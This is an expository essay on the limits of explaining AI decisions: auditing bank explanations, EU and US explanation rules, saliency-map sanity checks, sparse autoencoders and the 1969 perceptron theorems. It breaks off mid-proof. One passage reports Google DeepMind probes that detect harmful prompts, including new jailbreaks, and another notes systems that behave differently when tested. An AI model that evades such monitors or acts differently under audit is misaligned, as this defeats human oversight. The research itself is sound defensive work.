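Campaigners against discrimination send pairs of testers who differ only in the characteristic they suspect affects the decision. Two well-chosen applications can reveal discrimination that thousands of random ones miss. But the campaigners have to guess the right characteristic and find a profile for which it changes the decision.

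### How many decisions an auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask what a regulator or a group of users could learn by pooling many decisions and explanations. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around the applicant's file and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions in that region. For example, the bank might say that it refuses everyone with a credit score between 540 and 560 and debts between 44 and 46 per cent of income.

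The auditor chooses an error threshold, such as 30 per cent, and counts an explanation as poor if its rule is wrong about at least that share of the applicants in its region. The auditor must estimate what share of the bank's explanations are poor. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, but cannot choose the applicants or run the model.

Small regions make this difficult because the sample may contain few other applicants from the same region. One might hope to make up for this by combining evidence from many regions, but that can fail. Consider two banks:

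- At bank A, half of the explanations are always right within their regions, and the other half are wrong about 40 per cent of the applicants there.
- At bank B, every explanation is wrong about 20 per cent of the applicants in its region.

With a threshold of 30 per cent, half of bank A's explanations are poor and none of bank B's are. If the auditor has only one decision from each region, 20 per cent of the decisions contradict the rule at both banks, however many regions there are. Two decisions per region would help distinguish the banks, because both decisions would contradict the rule in 8 per cent of regions at bank A and 4 per cent at bank B. The proof uses cases that are much harder to tell apart. If the auditor wants an accuracy of 1 per cent, even 23 decisions from the same region give no information about which case it is.

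Let λ be the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region, and let ε be the error that the auditor will tolerate, both in the threshold and in the final estimate. With the constants from the proof, a sample of

n = 1/(2592 ε λ^(1 − 8ε))

explained decisions is not enough. Whatever procedure the auditor uses, there is some model and some explanation method for which the estimate will be wrong with probability at least one third. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

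| Share of applicants in the smallest region | Explained decisions that are not enough |
|---|---|
| One in a million | About 12,800 |
| One in a billion | About 7.4 million |
| One in a trillion | About 4.2 billion |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that an auditor can succeed with a number of decisions roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

This is a worst-case result. The proof uses a strange case in which the bank tells every applicant that it approves everyone in their region, even applicants it has just refused. An auditor who read a few of these letters would distrust the bank, even without an accurate estimate. A bank that lied more carefully would make each explanation match the recipient's own decision. The auditor could then find an error only by finding another applicant in the same region, so small regions would still help the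 bank avoid detection, although the theorem gives no figure for this case.

It is less clear how small the regions are in practice. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. They consider explanations that draw a straight boundary within a ball around the input. For an input on the outer sphere, any such explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one billionth of the data.

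They expect explanations of image classifiers to be extremely local too, but they infer this from how the methods work and do not measure it. They think anchors can be both useful and auditable for tabular data with few features, such as a simple loan application. Their framework does not cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule that an auditor could test within it.

### Giving the auditor more access

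An auditor who can run the model on any application no longer has to wait for real applicants to fall within the region an explanation's rule covers. About 740 runs are enough to estimate how often one explanation's rule is wrong in its region, to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. This number does not depend on the size of the region, provided the auditor can generate realistic applications from it. The auditor can then repeat the test for a random selection of explanations.

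Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, though they leave open what kind of access the auditor would need. A regulator could also require each explanation to cover a larger region. If every explanation had to cover at least 1 per cent of applicants, a sample of 10,000 decisions would contain about 100 or more from each region. But a simple rule may not fit so many applicants, as the three spheres show.

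Running the model remotely may not be enough if the company can recognise the auditor. Kayser-Bril recalls that Volkswagen and other manufacturers programmed some cars to behave differently during pollution tests. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore want at least part of the inspection to happen on the company's premises, just as food inspectors visit a restaurant's kitchen instead of judging its dishes. They also suggest research into cryptographic methods that would let a company prove its explanation is genuine.

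Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the decisions. Explanations that match can still mislead people in other ways.

### When the two sides want different things

Whether anyone needs such checks depends on whether the people who provide an explanation and those who use it have the same interests. A post signed Jessica on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University describes a talk in which von Luxburg distinguished between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, both groups want the explanation to be as accurate as possible, as when engineers debug their own model. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. For example, a lender may not want to reveal the true reason for a refusal, because applicants could then make the smallest change needed for approval.

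In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that most situations where people ask for explanations are adversarial. Different methods, or the same method with different settings, give different explanations of the same decision. A company can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without inventing anything. They conclude that post-hoc methods cannot achieve the law's aims.

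That argument draws on several disciplines and is not a theorem, and it applies more strongly to some companies than to others. A bank earns money from people who repay, so it has some reason to tell applicants how to become creditworthy. Regulators could also reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the explanation method and its baseline in advance, although the bank would still control the model.

Von Luxburg was not very hopeful about the cooperative setting either. n-Shapley values extend SHAP with terms for interactions among up to n features. They describe a model exactly if n is at least the size of the largest group of features that interact. With 20 features, an exact description takes 20 terms if none of them interact and 210 if they interact only in pairs, but 1,048,575 if all of them may interact. The method can therefore describe any model exactly, but the explanation is readable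 only if the model is already fairly simple.

### The claim that the law demands the impossible

Rao proves that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error all at once. The paper calls this a regulatory impossibility theorem. If capabilities are unrestricted, some models will be too complex for people to understand. The complexity gap theorem implies that any explanation simple enough to understand will differ from such a model on some input.

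The proof also has to show that the difference is more than negligible, but this step fails. Rao argues that the error becomes large once the model is complex enough, but the bound does not grow with complexity. Suppose a bank adds a patternless adjustment of at most 0.001 to each applicant's estimate. The model becomes extremely complex, yet the old formula still explains every estimate to within 0.001. The conclusion does hold for models that behave like random functions, but regulators would lose very little by giving up on explaining those.

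Rao describes three ways out of the conflict: restrict how complex a deployed model may be, accept a stated amount of error, or give up on explanations that people can understand. Rao also recommends stricter limits on error for riskier uses. Based on their inequality, Suzuki and Wang similarly advise governments and industry to assume that explanations of AI will never be completely faithful. This assumption is sensible for chatbots and image generators, which are their main concern, but too strong for a bank's short scoring rule, which is its own complete explanation.

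### What the texts say

Rao applies the theorem to Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act and suggests that its demands for transparency and accuracy may contradict each other. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation using the system, in this case the bank. The system's instructions must state how accurate it is and, "where applicable", include information that helps to explain its output. The article sets no maximum error or length for an explanation, so it does not demand the combination that Rao's theorem rules out.

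Applicants have a separate right under Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Part of this right has little to do with the model, since the system's role includes matters such as whether a loan officer could overrule it.

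In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long entitled applicants to the specific, principal reasons why a lender refused them credit. The lender cannot just reply that the applicant's score was too low, so "Your estimate was 0.35" would be accurate but insufficient.

None of these texts, as worded, makes the demands that lead to the main impossibility results:

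| Possible demand | Do the texts make it? | What would follow if they did |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation determines the model's output for every input | No | Some models would need a very long explanation |
| The ranking of reasons stays the same after retraining | No | No faithful ranking could do this if equally good models disagree |
| The explanation always shows a way to approval and varies continuously with the file | No | No single attribution could do both for some models |
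| The explanation is the shortest possible | No | Finding it could take too long |
| The explanation gives the main reasons for this decision | Yes | The bank may be able to comply, but the applicant may be unable to check |

The last demand is still open to dispute, because "main" and "principal" require the bank to separate important reasons from minor ones, and two attribution methods can disagree about which are which. The bank can give both reasons if two are nearly tied, so the texts require a selection of reasons, not a unique ranking. But if the bank may choose its method, it can pick one that leaves out an embarrassing reason.

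SHAP values alone cannot guarantee that a higher credit score would have helped an applicant. Before a bank sends a letter naming the score as a main reason for a denial, it should check by running the model with a higher score.

### Language models that assess borrowers

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make a narrower claim about financial systems built on large language models. Their position paper, *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, compares explanation methods with six regulatory frameworks, including the AI Act and US rules, and concludes that the methods systematically fail to meet the requirements.

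Computing exact SHAP values can take a lot of computation, which a lender can avoid by sampling. LIME's feature rankings vary when the calculation is repeated on the same input. Language models can describe their reasoning in words, but in controlled experiments only 1 of 426 biased outputs mentioned the feature that had caused the bias. The limits found for LIME and language models are empirical, and a better method might overcome them.

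A lender cannot wait for that method, however. If it has to give true reasons for its loan decisions and cannot find them for a language model, it can use a different kind of model. Guo and colleagues likewise call for either fundamental advances in interpreting language models or limits on their deployment. When nobody can fulfil the duty for one kind of model, lenders can still fulfil it with another, so the duty restricts which models they may use. This is the first of Rao's three ways out.

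### Explanations as a means to challenge decisions

The wording of Article 86 does not settle what makes an explanation meaningful. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) reads the article as a way to help people exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC likewise insists that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper about credit scoring, argues that purely technical explanations do not give applicants knowledge they can act on, and calls for "justifiable" AI instead.

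If this is the purpose of the right, the results on verification matter more than those on the length of explanations or the computation they require. An applicant who disputes a false reason may win the argument about their debts without learning that the bank objected to their nationality. Bordt and colleagues point out that other mechanisms can often serve the aims behind duties to explain better than explanations do. For example, a direct test for discrimination compares the bank's decisions without relying on its account of them.

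The duties on high-risk systems in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 13, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I.

Article 86 is in a different chapter. The postponement does not mention that chapter in the amended timetable, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 should apply to it. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can already rely on it.

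Public authorities have more access than applicants do. The European Union's amending regulation refers to powers for the AI Office to request information and conduct on-site inspections of the systems it supervises. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the national market surveillance authorities. If authorities use these powers to compare explanations with the model, they can check the explanations more directly than an applicant can alone.

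## What experiments show about the limits of current methods

An authority with access to a bank's model can test the explanation method as well as the explanations. One simple test is to ruin the model on purpose and see whether the explanations change. Researchers have run many such experiments, and current methods have failed a good number of them. What a failure means for explanation in general depends on whether a theorem predicts it, whether a better method avoids it, and whether the explanation is at fault.

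### Saliency maps of a ruined network

A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels in an image that matter to the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. If a saliency map depends on what the model has learned, it should change in both tests.

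Maps of the plain gradient changed, as did those of GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU unit, which gives cleaner maps. It failed the test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using any model.

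The signs of Integrated Gradients' attributions stopped correlating with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily mistake them for explanations of a working network.

Theory explains part of this. Adebayo and colleagues cite a finding by Nie and colleagues that, under certain conditions, Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the weights. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied eight methods that pass a score backwards through the network by modified rules. For every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of later layers, and the paper gives theoretical reasons for both the failure and the exception. These reasons apply to particular calculation rules and not to the plain gradient,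 so they do not rule out explaining the same network in another way.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that when a map stays the same after the model changes, the cause is partly the test pictures and not only the explanation method. If a picture contains a single digit on an empty background, even a random network responds mostly to the digit, so a correct map would highlight the digit for both the trained and the random network. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where they knew what a correct map would highlight. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. It did as well as the plain gradient.

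So Guided Backprop depends on the model to some extent. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a map may reflect the early layers, which training also changes, while ignoring the later ones. Yona and Greenfeld add that passing such a test means little, since a method can depend on the model and still describe it badly.

### Sparse autoencoders

The same kind of test works for methods that analyze a network's internals. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron stands for. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability have tried to solve this with sparse autoencoders.

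At each layer, the language model Gemma 2 2B represents every word or piece of a word as a list x of 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that approximates this list as a sum:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, itself a list of 2,304 numbers, and zⱼ measures how strongly that direction is present. There are many more directions than numbers in the list, for example 73,728, but for any one word only about a hundred of the zⱼ should differ from zero. A common way to achieve this is to choose the directions, and the rule that computes the zⱼ, so as to minimise

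‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

where x̂ is the approximation and λ sets the price of using many directions at once. Researchers call each unit of the autoencoder a latent. (They also call it a feature, but it is not an input feature such as income.) The hope is that each latent stands for one concept that the language model uses.

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers use another language model. They give it passages where a latent is most active, and it generates a description, such as "words about economic development". They then score the description by how well it predicts which other words activate the latent.

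### High scores for untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) computed these scores for the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies with random weights. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every occurrence of every word, and the scores fell to about chance.

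The latents that an autoencoder finds in an untrained network are usually interpretable in a trivial way. In an untrained network with 6.9 billion parameters, one latent was most active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Even random weights preserve some information about the input word, which the autoencoder can detect. A description of such a latent can therefore be correct without revealing anything the network learned.

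The problem here is mainly with the score. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each latent, the trained models' latents responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those of the random copies mostly responded to one or a few. They state that their result does not imply that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models. No impossibility theorem predicts this result, and a better measure already reduces the problem.

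Testing whether autoencoders recover the right directions requires data where those directions are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such data by adding up a few directions at a time from a list of 3,200, some common but most rare. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on the sums. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, normally a good result, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

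An autoencoder can miss most of the directions and still reconstruct the data fairly well because it learns the common ones first. In this experiment, the most common 8 per cent of directions account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. Such an autoencoder may be good enough for describing typical behaviour, but it is little help for finding a rare and dangerous concept.

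Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values or allowed to move only slightly. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and did about as well in tests of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The results count less against autoencoders than these scores suggest, because each restricted version could still learn something. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, which leaves considerable room for learning. Still, if the scores hardly drop under such restrictions, a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

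### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Where the correct answers are unknown, researchers can also test whether autoencoders are useful for a task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect prompts asking for help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations whose weights are fitted to labelled examples.

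The researchers expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples than one that uses thousands of numbers. They tested this on new datasets, with new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 0.999. Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

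The language model evidently contained the information, since a weighted sum was enough to extract it. The autoencoder loses part of it. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones, the score on new prompts dropped by 0.04 to 0.05. But they could not determine why the latents did so badly. The language model may have no small set of concepts that add up to harmful intent, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail at this task. Or it may have such concepts but the autoencoder distorts or misses them, in which case a better autoencoder would succeed. The researchers write that fundamental problems are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

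No theorem shows which of these possibilities is correct. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had also reported disappointing results, but kept them as one tool among others. The autoencoders had been useful for checking the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental differences before training the linear probe, so the autoencoders probably contributed to its high score.

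*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods can detect such accidental patterns about as well as sparse autoencoders. Combining autoencoders with standard methods gave no consistent improvement over the standard methods alone. These results do not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

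Nobody knows how many explanations of a large language model would pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to try every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

The researchers first searched for circuits and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed the neurons' activity. They found 159 perfect matches, including some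 for each algorithm.

A smaller network shows how one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Its three hidden neurons compute A = x₁ + x₂, B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and C = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and its output is 0.5 + 0.5A − 1.5B − 0.5C.

| Inputs | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B is 1 if both inputs are 1, and C is 1 if neither is. But A takes three values, and a logic gate outputs only two. A computes OR if we count every value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Either way, the states of the three neurons determine the right output for every input, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one reading.

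When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has either none or at least 3,209.

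These counts include many explanations that differ little. A circuit with one superfluous neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it, and the same algorithm counts again if it is found in a different set of neurons. But a few real alternatives are enough to refute the assumption that the usual criteria always lead to a single explanation. The researchers tried the cases one by one, so the result is proved for those networks. It is a limit of the criteria, though, and stricter criteria might leave fewer candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

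### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues point out that physics does not need unique explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If people want an explanation only to predict what a model will do, any of several equivalent explanations will work.

Having several explanations becomes a problem when someone acts on one as if it were the only one. Suppose an analyst finds a circuit that produces an unwanted behaviour and disables that circuit. The behaviour may continue if another circuit can also produce it. The explanation does not have to be unique, but the analyst needs to find every such circuit or the neurons they share.

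An experiment can sometimes decide between rival explanations. If one implies that changing a certain neuron will reverse the decision and the other implies that it will not, the analyst can change the neuron and see. If two explanations imply the same result for every possible experiment, it is hard to say how they differ, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. The problem arises when explanations have passed the same tests but imply different results for a test that nobody has run. Reporting only one of them gives readers too much confidence in it.

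### The same sentence in other words

Even a single fixed method can give different explanations for inputs that mean nearly the same thing. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this in five families of language models. They tested sparse autoencoders, which reproduce their input, and transcoders, which have a similar design but imitate the output of a block of neurons.

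The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, picked one word in each that has several meanings, and paraphrased the text before it. Minor paraphrases replaced one word with a synonym, medium ones replaced every content word, and for major ones a language model rewrote the sentence. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations at the chosen word in all the paraphrases and took the smallest box that contains them. They searched this box for the point where the 20 most active latents differ most from those for the original sentence.

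The table shows the overlap between the two lists of 20 latents, which is the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 10 latents have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The first figure is the average over the model's layers, and the figure in brackets is for the worst layer.

| Model and method | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
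| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
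| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

Ladner and Althoff write that minor paraphrases reduce the overlap by 73 per cent and major ones by 95 per cent. These figures apply only to the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder. For most of the other layers, a minor paraphrase leaves an average overlap between about 0.5 and 0.8.

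The figures also come from a search for the worst point in each box, and most points in a box do not correspond to any sentence, so two real paraphrases may well share more latents than the table suggests. But the search may have missed a worse point, so the overlap that holds throughout the box could be lower than the table shows.

### Certified bounds and retraining

A search can find bad cases but cannot rule out worse ones, so Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits in image networks. For an autoencoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that

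|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ δ

for every point x in the box and every number xᵢ in its list. The search gives a value that δ cannot be below, and the verifier gives a value that certainly works. For minor paraphrases in the second layer or so of Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 latents, the median values were 0.055 and 0.225. For major paraphrases, they were 0.187 and 1.935.

In GPT-2, the verifier's value rises in later layers, and the search also found larger errors there, so a weak verifier alone can't explain the rise. Ladner and Althoff consider these errors arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

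The researchers retrained the autoencoder for one of GPT-2's middle layers with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors, and the certified bound fell by roughly 90 per cent. The autoencoder also became sparser, with an average of 14 active latents for an ordinary sentence, down from 74. But the improvement depends on how much the input may vary. The median bound fell from 320 to 95 when each number could vary by 0.1 in either direction, but rose from 11 to 30 when each could vary by only 0.01. Retraining seems to have made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs while reducing its errors on unusual ones.

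A smaller error did not make the list of active latents stable either. The verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the original 20 latents.

The language model may cause part of this instability, since its prediction of the next word changed for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. When a synonym changes the model's prediction, a faithful explanation should change too, so an autoencoder with the same active latents for both sentences would be misleading. Ladner and Althoff therefore attribute the remaining instability to the model. That is reasonable but not certain, because the 21 per cent and the overlaps measure different inputs. The first refers to real paraphrases and the second to the worst points in a box, so one cannot subtract one from the other. A more direct test would measure the overlap only for paraphrases that barely change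 the model's predictions. If the latents still changed as much, changes in the model's predictions could not explain it.

No impossibility theorem predicts the overlaps in the table. Each certificate is a theorem, but only about one autoencoder and one box, and the retrained autoencoder had better certificates.

### Where looking inside has helped

Mechanistic interpretability has succeeded mostly on narrow tasks. Barez and colleagues mention circuits that language models use to identify the indirect object of a sentence and circuits that small networks use for modular arithmetic. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

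In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic problem by having the language model Qwen2.5-7B operate live websites. They gave it a list of the available actions at every step, but in 32.6 per cent of 2,071 steps it chose an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

A linear probe could predict these mistakes from the model's activations before the model had written a word of its answer, with a score of 0.80 on the same scale as before. The researchers then shifted the activations along the probe's direction, a technique known as steering. This corrected 85 per cent of the mistakes but spoiled 7 per cent of the valid actions. They also tried to find the components responsible and to strengthen or weaken them. The best of these changes corrected 8.9 per cent of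 the mistakes and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid actions. If the same rates held for 1,000 steps, the results would be:

| Change to the model | Mistakes that remain | Valid actions spoiled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | 0 | 326 |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 49 | 47 | 96 |
| Best change to components | 297 | 16 | 313 |

Steering would remove about 70 per cent of the faulty actions, which is a practical success, but it is incomplete as an explanation. The probe's direction indicates that a mistake is coming but not why, and steering lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

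The search for components failed partly because the model does not always get its information from the same place. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions in those cases, the model recovered the value from its record of earlier actions. Standard circuit-finding methods assume that the same few places matter in every example. This assumption held well enough for the narrow tasks, but Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents need methods that don't rely on it.

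### Inferring too much from a failure or a theorem

Korznikov and colleagues ran an easier version of their experiment with known directions, in which all 3,200 directions were equally common. One kind of autoencoder, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another kind, BatchTopK, recovered only three directions, and the two other kinds did about as badly. The directions could therefore be recovered from this data, even though three of the four methods failed. TopK differs from BatchTopK mainly in limiting the number of active latents for each example separately, instead of for a whole batch of examples.

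Failures can't prove that a problem has no solution, but they are still evidence. If many good researchers try many different methods and all of them fail, an easy solution is less likely to exist, and a laboratory may reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

It is also easy to wrongly blame an observed failure on a theorem. Finding small circuits is NP-hard, but that may not be why researchers often find poor ones. One way to check is to remove the difficulty that the theorem describes and see whether the failure goes away. Méloux and colleagues did this in effect by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively, and they still could not single out one explanation. Hardness and underdetermination are therefore separate problems, although they suggest that the first may lead to the second. The XOR network has thousands of explanations that are easy to find, and a problem can also be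 hard when it has only one solution, as with a combination lock.

The same check works for other theorems. For example, in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on images, methods that are not complete and linear did no better than SHAP. If an explanation fails because it is too short, longer ones should have smaller errors. For the web agents, a faster search would help only if a small set of responsible components exists. The researchers' results suggest that there may be none, in which case even unlimited computing power would not help.

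A successful experiment does not refute a worst-case theorem either. Google DeepMind's linear probe was almost perfect on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts, but someone deliberately looking for a prompt on which it fails may find one.

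## The perceptron theorems of 1969 as a precedent

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about simple neural networks. Many readers concluded that neural networks in general had no future. Today's language models are neural networks, so that conclusion was wrong. The limits proved for explanation methods might be overcome in the same way, but how likely that is depends on what Minsky and Papert proved and how later researchers got around it.

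### Perceptrons and their order

A perceptron in Minsky and Papert's sense has a grid of inputs, the retina, and each input is either on (1) or off (0). Association units each look at some of the inputs and compute a yes-or-no answer from them. An output unit multiplies each answer by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights and the threshold. (The perceptrons that Barceló and colleagues compared with other models are the special case in which every association unit passes on a single input.)

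The order of a perceptron is the largest number of inputs that any one association unit receives. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can perform it. In their introduction, Minsky and Papert (1969) complain that people use words such as "local" and "global" loosely, and they want a sharp theory instead. Order gives "local" a precise meaning, because we can call a task local if its order stays the same however large the retina gets.

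The theorems depend on a limit on order, because without one a single association unit could take input from the whole retina and compute the answer by itself. The limit also suited the machines of the time. A team led by Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron, built the Mark 1, which had 400 inputs and 512 association units, each able to receive connections from at most 40 inputs (Olazaran, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, 1991).

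### Four inequalities

The best-known limitation concerns XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a perceptron of order 1 has weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. To compute XOR, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the first and last inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t. Adding the middle two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, so no weights satisfy all four.

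One extra unit, h, solves the problem. It outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5.

| Inputs | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In Minsky and Papert's terms, this two-layer network is a perceptron of order 2, because h depends on both inputs. The perceptrons in their book can therefore compute XOR. Their main theorems are about what happens as the number of inputs grows.

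### Parity and connectedness

Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs by asking whether an odd number of them are on. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on n inputs has order n. The Mark 1 would have needed an association unit with 400 connections, ten times its limit. The proof goes roughly as follows:

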